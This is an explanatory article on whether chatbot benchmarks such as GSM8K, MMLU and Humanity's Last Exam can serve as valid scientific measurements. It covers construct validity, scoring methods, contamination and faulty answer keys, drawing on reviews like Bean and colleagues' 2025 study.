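# Can Chatbot Benchmarks Be Repaired as Scientific Measurements, or Are They Flawed by Design?

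## What a chatbot benchmark is and what the dispute is about

In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. Chatbot benchmarks test large language models, the programs behind services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on anything from school arithmetic to medical knowledge, programming and safety. Universities, research institutes and the companies that sell the models publish these benchmarks. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their scores on one or more benchmarks, or by users' votes.

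Developers use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model, and companies advertise them. The European Union's AI Act also calls for risk assessments based on "appropriate technical tools and benchmarks", as the Oxford Internet Institute pointed out in *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025). Almost everyone in the dispute thinks benchmarks are flawed. They disagree about whether the flaws are mistakes of method, which better methods can correct, or follow from what benchmarks are for.

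### From an ability to a headline

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 grade-school math word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI released with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Here is one of them, slightly reworded: Beth bakes four batches of cookies in a week, two dozen to a batch, and 16 people share them equally. How many does each person get? Four batches of two dozen make 96 cookies, and 96 divided by 16 is 6. GSM8K is old and easy for current models, but it clearly shows all the parts of a benchmark.

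Cobbe and colleagues wanted to know how well models reason through several steps of mathematics. Psychologists call this kind of ability a construct, meaning something that a test's makers want to measure but can only infer. Turning a construct into concrete tasks and a scoring rule is called operationalisation. For GSM8K, the team used problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic and that a bright middle-school student could solve. Contractors wrote the problems, other contractors solved them, and the team kept a problem only if the two answers matched. The team assigned about 7,500 problems to training and 1,000 to testing, and published both sets.

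The same problem can be put to a model in more than one way. The prompt, which is the text the model receives, contains the problem and often instructions or worked examples. Other conditions vary too. Cobbe and colleagues gave their models a calculator, whereas *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models on many benchmarks, had the models do the arithmetic themselves. Writing out the steps also makes a large difference. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) to give only the final answer, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. So two published GSM8K scores can come from what are, in effect, different tests.

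The model's answer is usually a few lines of working and a number. A program compares the number with the answer key and ignores the working, a rule called exact match. A model that reaches 6 by the route above earns a point, but so does one that reaches 6 through two errors that cancel out. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that some solutions do reach the right answer by flawed reasoning. A model can also solve a puzzle but be marked wrong for breaking an overly strict formatting rule.

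A model's score is the share of problems on which it earned a point. The test has about 1,000 problems, so each point adds about a tenth of a percentage point to the score, whether it comes from the problem about Beth's cookies or from one with eight steps. The ranking lists the models in order of score.

The public claim comes last and is less firmly supported. Saying that one model solves grade-school word problems better than another stays close to the test result, but saying that it reasons better goes well beyond it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the Oxford-led review at the centre of the dispute, calls GSM8K "generally valid" for school maths but asks for more clarity where people stretch the result to logical reasoning.

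A little over two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) showed how a high score can leave the claim drawn from it in doubt. Cobbe and colleagues had estimated, by what they called a naive extrapolation, that a model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of the problems after ordinary training on their data. *TinyGSM* describes small models that passed 80%. Its researchers had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, generate many problems in GSM8K's style, with solutions written as short programs, and trained the small models on them. This training alone raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 44.6% to 68.2%, and a second model that picked the best of several candidate answers supplied the rest of the gain. The researchers disclosed all of this, but the score alone cannot show whether the small models learned to reason about quantities or only to solve GSM8K problems.

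### Answer keys, judges and votes

Most benchmarks work like GSM8K, with a fixed answer to each question. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching for at least part of the scoring. Multiple-choice tests also have fixed answers. One example is MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level questions on which companies often quote their scores. An answer key is easy to apply, and everyone who uses it gets the same result, but every task must have a short answer that a program can recognise.

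A summary or a piece of advice has no single correct answer, so somebody has to grade it, and the score depends partly on the grader. People did some of the grading in 13.0% of the reviewed benchmarks, and another language model did some in 17.1%. Human graders cost money and disagree with one another. Model graders are cheap, but they tend to favour their own output, as the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, notes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

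Some leaderboards use neither an answer key nor a grader. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a user compares answers from two models and votes for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. Strictly speaking, LMArena is not a benchmark, because users ask their own questions rather than a fixed set, but companies and the press treat its results much like benchmark scores. The votes measure what people prefer, so a model that wrongly said Beth's 16 friends would get eight cookies each might well win some votes if its answer was warm and neatly laid out.

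### What makes a score a measurement

Psychologists have studied what test scores mean for much longer than computer scientists have, and both sides of the benchmark dispute borrow their vocabulary. One borrowed term is reliability, which is how consistent a score stays when the same model is tested again under equivalent conditions. Chatbots usually generate text partly at random, so a model may solve a problem on one run and miss it on the next. If its total score varies by five points between runs, a two-point lead over another model is weak evidence that it is better.

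A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. A model that had memorised GSM8K's answer key would score close to 100% every time. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) defines reliability as agreement between two very similar ways of measuring a trait, and validity as agreement between two very different ways. Running GSM8K twice checks only its reliability. Checking its validity requires comparing the score with a very different measure, such as whether the same model can help a shopkeeper with the accounts.

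Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the construct, the quality the test is meant to measure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the standard account. Cronbach and Meehl wrote it after serving on an American Psychological Association committee that tried to settle what researchers should establish before publishing a test. An employer who wants productive workers can check a test by seeing whether high scorers turn out to be productive. But no single outcome settles whether a test measures anxiety, so the paper proposes gathering many kinds of evidence and seeing which interpretation of the scores survives.

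They illustrated this with an invented test whose scores correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one.) The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness, at .45, and with an existing anxiety scale, at .68, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. These results make ambition look like a poor explanation and support anxiety, even though nobody has observed anxiety directly.

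For a mathematics benchmark, the main kinds of evidence would look like this:

- Content validity: the questions cover the field that the claim covers. AIME, an exam that students sit without calculators, uses numbers that suit hand arithmetic, so a benchmark that borrows its questions says little about sums with large numbers.
- Convergent validity: scores agree with other tests of the same construct. Models that do well on one mathematics benchmark should do well on others such as MATH and FrontierMath, the example in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).
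- Discriminant validity: scores agree less with tests of different constructs. If mathematics scores rise and fall in step with scores on film trivia, the benchmark has not isolated mathematics.
- Predictive validity: scores forecast performance outside the test. A school that picks the higher-scoring model as a homework tutor should see fewer wrong explanations.

Discriminant validity is the easiest of these to forget, because high correlations look like success. Campbell and Fiske give the George Washington Social Intelligence Test as an example of a test that lacks it. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at only .30, .23 and .31. They correlated at .31, .48 and .47 with the matching parts of a test of mental alertness, which was meant to measure something else. The data gave no evidence that social intelligence was a separate trait.

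The psychologist Samuel Messick, of the Educational Testing Service, later combined these ideas in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). He argued that validity is a property of the meaning people give a score, not of the test itself. Whether GSM8K is valid therefore depends on what people take its scores to show. Messick named two ways an interpretation can fail. The test can leave out part of the construct, as GSM8K leaves out geometry and proof, or something irrelevant to the construct can affect the scores. For example, hard reading passages lower the scores of people who know the subject, and a familiar passage raises the scores of people who have seen it before. Messick also treated the consequences of a test's use as evidence about its validity, which matters a good deal once companies compete over the results.

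### The positions

The dispute took its present form in November 2025, when Bean and colleagues published their review. They found weaknesses in almost every benchmark they examined and called for better methods. A commentator replied that benchmarks are marketing, not science, so better methods would miss the point.

Those who think benchmarks can be repaired see them as young and careless science. Bean and colleagues recommend, among other things, that benchmark makers define the ability before they test it, sample questions that represent the whole task, report margins of error, check for leaks into training data, and explain why the score supports the claim. Psychology and medicine have worked this way for decades, and the Oxford Internet Institute called the problems "fixable" in its announcement. The reviewers see nothing in the nature of a benchmark that prevents these changes, though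 they expect them to take sustained effort from researchers and don't expect every benchmark to meet every item on their checklist.

People who think benchmarks are flawed by design base their case on who uses the scores and why. They argue that benchmarks developed as a way to run competitions and now help to sell products, so a more careful test will be drawn into the same competition and fail in the same way. Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco make a structural version of this case in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026), an essay in Issues in Science and Technology. They grant that benchmarks can be valuable, but hold that the same competitive pressures shape both the tests and the models. Schools that depend on standardised test results teach to the test, and AI developers do the same, except that training can use the benchmark itself as the reward. The essay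 overstates this when it describes models as adapting during an evaluation. Running a benchmark does not ordinarily change the model, and a developer has to decide to train for it. But that decision is easy to make, as the small GSM8K models show, and a developer would have the same reason to train for any replacement for GSM8K.

Hardt accepts nearly all the criticisms of benchmarks but still thinks they have worked. He argues that models' scores rarely carry over from one test to another, but their ranking often does. A benchmark can therefore show which of two methods is better without measuring how good either is. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo similarly argues that researchers need a compass that points towards better models, while regulators need a certificate that a system is fit for use, and that a score useful to researchers may be worthless to regulators. Hardt's best evidence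 comes from image recognition, however, and he warns that language models have been trained on unequal and unknown amounts of test-like material, which can distort their ranking too. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports his view that benchmarking is "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable", so he leans towards repair, at least for the future.

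### What evidence would decide it

The history of benchmarks alone cannot settle whether they are flawed by design. Cronbach and Meehl point out that thermometry began with nothing better than the sense of touch, and that psychologists first valued Binet's intelligence scale because it tended to agree with schoolteachers' opinions. Both instruments outgrew these beginnings, and a test built to run a contest might too. The comparison with thermometers is limited, though, because developers can train a chatbot to score higher on a benchmark. Benchmarks are flawed by design only if their purpose still makes them worse as measurements.

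Each view therefore implies a prediction. If repair works, a fix should last after developers have had time and reason to get around it, and scores on the repaired benchmark should predict how models perform in real use. The second requirement is harder to meet, since a test can have clean questions and proper margins of error without measuring how well models do the work people want done.

If benchmarks are flawed by design, faults should return after each fix, and it should be possible to trace them to the purposes that benchmarks serve. Recurrence alone proves little. The best models may all score near 100% simply because models have improved, and a harder test can then replace the old one. Some faults can also be explained without an incentive. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of GSM8K's problems contained serious errors, and ordinary human mistakes could account for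 those. By contrast, the reward for a high score explains why developers train heavily on questions that resemble a benchmark's.

If benchmark rankings are valid, models should keep their order on fresh questions even when their scores change. Language models should also keep their order after researchers give them all the same practice, for instance by briefly training each one on the same task before the test. If equal practice changes the order, the old ranking partly reflected how well each model had been prepared for the test.

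The answer may differ from one part of a benchmark to another, and the same evidence can fit more than one view. Models do markedly worse on newly written questions that resemble GSM8K's. Bean and colleagues read this as a likely sign of contamination, the presence of test material in training data, and recommend a held-out set of questions withheld from developers. A critic who thinks benchmarks are flawed by design can accept that diagnosis and still expect developers to train their models for questions like the hidden ones. The drop in scores cannot settle that disagreement, but the record of benchmarks that hid their questions might.

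## Defining the ability a benchmark is meant to measure

A benchmark's makers have to say what ability they want to measure before anyone can judge its questions or scoring. "Reasoning" could mean doing sums, planning a journey or spotting a fallacy, and each would need different questions. Bean and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on how benchmark makers handle this step.

### How benchmark makers define what they test

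The team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then screened out off-topic papers, which left 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, they recorded how its authors defined the ability, chose the tasks, scored the answers and interpreted the results.

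Usually one expert assessed each paper, but a second expert also assessed each paper in a random sample of 46. Agreement between the two averaged 0.524, where 0 is the level expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. At that level, two experts would give the same answer to a yes-or-no question about 76% of the time. The percentages that follow are therefore approximate, especially where the experts had to use their judgement.

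Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they measured. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning that experts use the term in several ways or have no clear definition of it. By these figures, only about two benchmarks in five had a stated definition that most people in the field would accept. The appendix gives slightly different raw counts, 225 contested and 203 agreed, so the contested share can only be given as about half.

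People disagree about what makes a chatbot harmless, but a benchmark can still measure harmlessness if its maker picks one meaning and states it. One "harmlessness" benchmark may test for dangerous instructions and another for insults, so the two may rank the same chatbots differently without either being wrong. Readers who see only the name may not realize that the benchmarks test different things.

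Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) distinguish four levels of measurement in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. For harmlessness, the background concept would be everything people mean by the word. The systematised concept would be one explicit version, such as "does not help anyone injure another person". The instrument would be a set of risky requests with a grading rule, and the measurements would be the grades on individual replies. They argue that machine learning researchers tend to skip the systematised concept and go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Anyone who wants to dispute the definition then has to infer it from the questions.

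In 61.2% of the benchmarks, the authors also described the ability they measured as a composite of several parts. "Agentic capabilities", for example, might include recognising what a user wants and producing output in a format that other software can read. A single score hides which part a model is bad at. Most benchmarks of composite abilities did measure the parts separately, and the appendix lists only 46 that did not.

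The link from definition to task was weaker. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a plain-language request into a working database query, while 40.7% used at least some artificial tasks. One artificial task tests "theory of mind", the ability to understand other people's mental states, by having models read invented conversations and answer questions about what each speaker believes. Artificial tasks can isolate an ability well, but researchers then have to show that success on them carries over to real conversations.

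Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Some evidence that the benchmark measured what its authors wanted appeared in 53.4%, but the bar was low enough that authors could meet it by suggesting that their design captured users' intentions better. Bean and colleagues also report that 31.2% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting. The appendix shows that most of these, 119 benchmarks, qualified because the experts judged the benchmark itself realistic. Only 23 papers compared benchmark results with results from a setting closer to real use.

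The experts were more favorable about the authors' claims, judging that they stayed within the authors' own definition in 435 cases and went beyond it in only 18. This is limited reassurance, since an author who defines "reasoning" broadly can make a broad claim and still pass. But it suggests that much of the exaggeration about benchmark scores comes from people other than the benchmark's makers.

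The sample consists of conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which are the ones that critics who call benchmarks marketing have most reason to suspect. It does include work by company researchers, with 33 papers from industry alone and 186 from mixed teams. But 230 papers came from academic institutions alone, and Bean and colleagues found weaknesses in nearly every paper in the sample. Selling a product can't directly explain the flaws in those academic benchmarks. Haste and habit are likelier causes, and better methods can help with both. A critic could reply that academics also compete, for publications and attention.

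### The checklist applied to GSM8K

From these findings Bean and colleagues drew eight recommendations, each with a short checklist, and tried them out on GSM8K.

| Recommendation | What GSM8K's makers did | What the reviewers would add |
|---|---|---|
| Define the ability | Described school problems in basic arithmetic, useful for probing "informal reasoning" | An estimate of how much of the difficulty is reading and how much is logic |
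| Measure only that ability | Gave their own models a calculator, so that slips in arithmetic mattered less | A rule that models answer with an expression, which the scoring program works out |
| Use representative questions | Gave the writers varied starting prompts and had other people check the problems | Reworded versions of the same questions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Wrote new problems | Nothing |
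| Prepare for contamination | Published all the questions | A held-out set, and a unique string of text that helps to trace leaked copies |
| Compare models with statistics | Used many questions and reported the spread over several runs | Nothing |
| Analyse the errors | Did no such analysis | A classification of the mistakes models make |
| Justify the claim | Explained how the problems improve on earlier sets | An account of how word problems relate to logical reasoning in general |

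The claim about grade-school maths holds up fairly well under this examination. Anyone who doubts it can check whether the questions resemble the maths that children do at school. The main reservation is contamination.

GSM8K scores do not support the claim about reasoning in general. GSM8K's makers wrote that the difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and the score does not separate the two. In the problem about Beth's cookies, a model might misread "two dozen to a batch" as two dozen altogether, share 24 cookies among 16 people and answer 1.5. Its logic would be sound given what it understood. Another model might read the problem correctly but not know which operation comes first. Both would get zero. A new version of either model could gain points by reading more carefully, and a company could announce the gain as better reasoning.

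Even if every GSM8K problem tested only logic, it would still be logic applied to small quantities in short stories. The score doesn't show how the model would handle a legal argument or a faulty experiment, which would need separate tests.

The checklist is sensible, but the researchers based it on their reading of the 445 papers and on discussion. They did not test whether benchmarks that follow more of the advice predict real performance better. Advice was already plentiful, so if benchmarks stay poor, lack of guidance will not be the reason. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a paper on how to report AI evaluations, gathered 730 recommendations from 52 studies.

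### Why a finite test cannot stand for a general ability

The reviewers want broad terms defined better, but Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) had already argued that no definition will help with the broadest terms. Their paper, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, predates ChatGPT, and Bean and colleagues used it for their own definition of a benchmark. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a Sesame Street character, visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. The museum has a Carrot Room, a room for things you find on a wall, and a last door, marked "Everything Else", that leads outside.

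In the 1980s, researchers in speech recognition and machine translation adopted the common task framework, in which teams compete on shared data and a referee scores every team by the same rule on unseen data. These tests work, and their tasks are clearly defined. A speech recogniser, for example, has to turn a recording into the right words, and people can check whether the test recordings resemble the ones it will have to transcribe in practice.

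A dataset is finite, so its makers must decide what to include. "Language understanding" and "visual understanding" have no set boundaries to guide that decision. If the test is to represent a general ability, its makers need a principled way to choose, such as a theory of what the ability consists of. Raji and colleagues examined how two famous benchmarks were put together and found that their makers had chosen the contents mostly for convenience.

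GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a set of English-language tasks. Its developers informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and dropped those with licensing problems, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. The eight or nine tasks that remained were reasonable things to test, but nobody had derived them from an account of what understanding a language involves. The tasks also mixed knowledge of English with knowledge of the world, which has no obvious limit.

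The other was ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. Its makers took their categories from an existing database of English words. By one count, 45% of the pictures came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. A search in Hindi would have produced quite different pictures of weddings, and even of spices. Every selection is local in this way, but people forget this once the benchmark becomes known as the test of vision.

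A high score therefore shows success on the chosen tasks, and the data do not support reading it as general ability. When Microsoft's DeBERTa model beat the human score on SuperGLUE, the harder successor to GLUE, the company called this "an important milestone toward general AI". Raji and colleagues argue that adding more tasks would not turn such a benchmark into a measure of general ability.

The same problem arises for chatbots with MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level questions. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that it has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If every question counts equally, a model that improves by ten percentage points in law gains about 1.3 points overall, while the same improvement in chemistry adds about 0.2. Law counts almost six times as much as chemistry because the makers included more questions on it, though no theory of intelligence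 makes it that much more important.

The argument is strong against broad claims, but the museum example overstates how much a benchmark's finite size matters. An opinion poll is finite too, and a thousand well-chosen people can represent a country of millions because the pollster knows who belongs to the population and can draw from it at random. The real obstacle for a test of "language understanding" is that nobody has defined the set of tasks it is meant to sample. There is no list to draw from, and no agreement on what would be on it.

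Benchmarks can still support narrow claims. A researcher can define fairly well what counts as a word problem with two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, write a varied set of them, and use a model's results to estimate how it would do on other problems of that kind. Raji and colleagues accept this and recommend benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks. For broader questions, they recommend other methods, such as audits, error analysis and tests designed to expose particular weaknesses.

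They also leave open whether a good theory could justify a broader claim. Intelligence tests for people are also finite, and psychologists defend them by showing how scores relate to other abilities and to later performance. Similar evidence might one day support a broad claim about chatbots.

The paper supports both sides of the dispute over repair. Raji and colleagues say the answer is not to fix or expand "general" benchmarks, so they consider those flawed by design. But their main reason is logical and would hold even if no company had ever advertised a score, and it does not apply to a benchmark with a limited scope and a name that reflects it.

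### Attaching validity to a claim

Cronbach and Meehl argued before Messick that validity belongs to an interpretation and not to a test: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a procedure. They ask exactly what someone is claiming, what that person measured, and how large the gap is between the two.

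Much depends on whether the claim concerns something directly measurable, which they call a "criterion," or a construct such as reasoning. Their main example is GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. They consider three claims people might base on a high score.

The narrowest claim is that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these sciences. The benchmark measures this almost directly, so we only need to check that the questions cover the three fields and that the result holds for similar questions outside the benchmark. Experts do much better than non-experts, which suggests that the questions test specialised knowledge.

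The next claim is that the model can answer specialised scientific questions in general, including ones that are not multiple-choice. This needs evidence that GPQA scores correlate with success on other measures, such as real graduate exams. The paper that introduced GPQA did not provide that evidence.

The broadest claim is that the model has a general ability to reason, beyond any human specialism. To support this claim, GPQA scores would have to agree with scores on other reasoning tests and differ from scores on memory tests. It is unclear whether they do, since a model might answer many of the questions from stored knowledge.

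Companies tend to prefer the broader versions. A policy brief by the same team, Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), mentions Anthropic's description of Claude as having "graduate-level reasoning capabilities". The brief argues that even rigorous benchmarks can mislead, because much of the problem is how people interpret and market the results.

The procedure also avoids some arguments about definitions. Suppose a publisher wants to know whether models that do well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, will also do well on exercises from a linear algebra textbook. The publisher can test several models on both and see whether the scores correlate. If they do, the olympiad score is useful for predicting performance on the textbook exercises, even if nobody agrees on what mathematical reasoning is.

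Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give the same idea a more formal shape. They write it as M(F) ∧ A → I: the measurements M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, imply an inference I. The measurements alone imply very little. A researcher should state the inference, list the assumptions it needs, gather evidence for and against each one, and then shrink the inference to fit the evidence. Applied to GSM8K, their scheme gives a series of steps, each of which depends on the ones before it:

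- Generalisation: the model would score about the same on new problems of the same kind. This holds if the model has had no access to the test questions, if the questions are independent draws from one source, and if there are enough of them.
- Extrapolation: the model would do as well on other collections of word problems. This requires performance that holds up when the wording, the source or the scoring rule changes.
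- Conceptualisation: the model is good at grade-school maths. The problems must then capture what matters in the subject, and the scoring must reflect what counts as doing it well.
- Decision: a school should use the model as a tutor. Now it also matters whether the rule for choosing a tutor reflects what the school values, treats groups of pupils fairly and avoids harmful side effects.

Freiesleben and Zezulka test the scheme on ImageNet. Other researchers had rebuilt its test set by following the original procedure, and models did 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, so the original error rates were a poor guide to how often a model would be wrong on other pictures. The scoring rule was also odd. A model could give five guesses, so "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" earned full marks for a picture of a miniature schnauzer, while a list with two other kinds of schnauzer but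 not the miniature earned none. But the order of the models hardly changed on the rebuilt test, and in another study 16 models kept nearly the same order on other image collections. This evidence fits Hardt's view that a benchmark can rank models without measuring how good they are.

This partly answers Raji and colleagues. ImageNet's categories were arbitrary, and its makers added 90 dog breeds to make the task harder, yet researchers learned something from the ranking about image classification well beyond those pictures. An arbitrary test can support a fairly broad claim if someone checks the claim against other tests. Chatbot rankings may not carry over as well because, as Hardt warns, chatbots' training differs. Sühr and colleagues also note that rankings hold steady only when the models have learned from the same data.

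Claim-centred frameworks still offer little help to people who want to measure reasoning or intelligence as such. A claim to measure either one needs what Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network, a map of how a construct relates to other constructs and to things people can observe. Salaudeen and colleagues say AI still lacks such a map, and Freiesleben and Zezulka doubt that anyone yet understands the workings of language models well enough to draw one. Until someone does, researchers can honestly make only narrower claims about what their benchmarks measure.

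The frameworks also depend on people who may lack the information or motive to apply them. Most researchers use benchmarks that others made, and an outsider often can't tell whether a company's model has trained on the questions. Applying a framework can expose an inflated claim, but a marketing department can skip that step and make the claim anyway. Stanford HAI wants policymakers to demand evidence that fits the claim, which would put some outside pressure on companies.

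### Tests written for people

Some benchmark makers borrow an existing test instead of defining an ability themselves. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of benchmarks drew at least some questions from human exams or other existing sources, and companies have advertised their models' results on university entrance tests and professional exams. These tests have decades of research behind them, but Sühr and colleagues object that the research was about people.

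An older objection was that developers could cheat. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) describes how programmers can study the puzzles in an intelligence test, solve them in the abstract and write the solution into a program, as one did in the 1960s. The program then passes without being able to learn anything new. Sühr and colleagues argue that scores on human tests may lose their meaning even if nobody cheats.

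Their key concept is measurement invariance. A test has it if two test-takers with the same level of a trait have the same chance of giving each answer, even if they belong to different groups. Psychologists check for it when they translate a questionnaire, because a phrase that signals shyness in one language may signal politeness in another. A simple model of an answer is X = α + λξ + ε, where ξ is the trait, λ (the "loading") is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, α is a baseline, and ε is everything else. If λ differs between people and chatbots, the same answer carries different information about each.

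Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, a standard 60-statement personality questionnaire 100 times. One statement, "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", should reflect open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60. The square of the loading is the share of the variation in answers that the trait accounts for, which was 36% for people. For GPT-4, the loading was 0.25 and the share was about 6%. Most of the variation in GPT-4's answers therefore came from something other than the trait that the statement measures in people.

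They also show how easily a chatbot can seem to have a human personality. People's average scores on the five traits lie near the middle of the scale, between 2.89 and 3.66 out of 5 in one sample. Many questionnaires include reversed statements, for which a 4 counts as a 2. If half the statements are reversed, a program that answers "agree a little" (a 4) to everything would average 3, which is within the human range.

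The GPT-4 experiment has a weakness, which Sühr and colleagues partly acknowledge. The human figures describe differences among 470 people, while the GPT-4 figures describe random variation in one model's answers. On 18 of the 60 statements, GPT-4 gave the same answer every time. One person who took the questionnaire 100 times might not reproduce the human pattern either. Sühr and colleagues report that other set-ups, such as telling the model to play different characters, also failed to reproduce the human pattern. The safest conclusion is that nobody should apply the human scoring to a chatbot without first checking that it works. The experiment does not show that chatbots have no stable traits.

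For tests of ability, the strength of the objection again depends on the claim. The claim that a model answered the questions on a bar exam correctly doesn't depend on any theory of human psychology. But a bar association relies on the exam because people who pass usually have other skills that the exam doesn't test, such as noticing that a court case doesn't exist. A chatbot that passes may lack those skills. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a US judge sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had made up. The incident illustrates the danger, although it doesn't show that exam scores led the lawyers to trust the system.

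This objection mostly doesn't apply to GSM8K, because its makers wrote it for models and the narrow claim concerns only the problems themselves. But the phrase "grade-school" invites a comparison with children. A teacher can assume that a pupil who solves an eight-step problem will manage most two-step ones, but models have a different pattern of difficulty. For example, research that Sühr and colleagues cite found that models do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, which would make no difference to a child who can do the sum.

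Critics of human tests and defenders of validity theory have much in common. Freiesleben and Zezulka agree that researchers should not simply give human tests to language models, but want to keep the methods psychologists use to validate tests. Sühr and colleagues want to apply the same methods to traits that distinguish one model from another. They also see an advantage over psychology, because a researcher can rerun a model from a fresh start, change one word of a question or give the model extra training, and see how the score changes.

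Psychologists calibrate a test on a sample of the people who will take it, but nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would be. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were variants of a few originals, so they can't be counted as independent test-takers. New models also keep arriving, and a test calibrated on last year's models may not suit this year's.

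## Faulty questions and unreliable scoring

A benchmark can test a well-defined ability and still mark answers incorrectly. If GSM8K's answer key said that Beth's friends got eight cookies each, a model that correctly answered six would be marked wrong. The paper that introduced GSM8K estimates that under 2% of the benchmark's problems contain serious errors, but audits of harder benchmarks have found much higher rates.

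### Wrong keys and unclear questions

Students assembled MMLU from material freely available online. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 5,700 of its questions, 100 from each of its 57 subjects. The experts judged whether the question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the answer key gave that option. They checked the original source where they could find it. More than 9% of these questions had a fault. After accounting for some subjects having many more questions than others, the team estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions had one.

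Many of the faults are mundane. In college chemistry, the extraction software mishandled questions that ran over several lines, so part of the question became option A and option D was lost. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include. Law questions are based on American law but don't state this. Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57% of the questions checked and a wrong answer key for about a third of them. When several experts checked the same questions in five error-prone subjects, their agreement on which were faulty ranged from 0.64 to a perfect 1.0, so the counts are fairly reliable.

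These errors matter more as models improve. A model that knew every answer would score about 94% on MMLU, plus any points it gained by happening to match errors in the answer key. The best models already score above 90%, so part of their shortfall from 100% comes from errors in the key. In law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that these models had memorised the published answers, including the wrong ones.

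### Questions that only specialists can check

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, built Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) because models had nearly mastered tests like MMLU. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, wrote its 2,500 questions, with $500,000 in prizes for the best ones. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the organisers' own account, explains that contributors first had to try each question on several leading models, and the organisers rejected it if the models got it right. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that went on to human reviewers.

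This filter keeps hard questions, but it also keeps questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one of those correctly is marked wrong. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong key, and models can solve 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 sound questions and leaves 190, together with nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%. If better models could solve 95% of the sound questions, about half of the remaining questions would be faulty.

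The human reviewers who were supposed to catch these errors spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The organisers also rewarded outsiders for reporting mistakes until March 2025, and Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the exam's leaderboard page, says they removed every error that those reports correctly identified.

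Many errors remained in Humanity's Last Exam. In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI systems that search scientific literature, published a check of the exam's 321 chemistry and biology questions without images, carried out by one of its own systems and independent experts. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the rest depended on interpretation. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Researchers have made only five atoms of oganesson, and it is probably a solid. The organisers then ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, or 25% when they counted every answer that at least one reviewer disputed.

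Physics has similar problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models reason, found that 16 of the 99 HLE physics questions it examined closely had a wrong or physically impossible answer. Others had more than one defensible answer. For example, a question about metal fatigue required the solver to assume a maximum number of loading cycles. The answer key used ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that used it got no credit.

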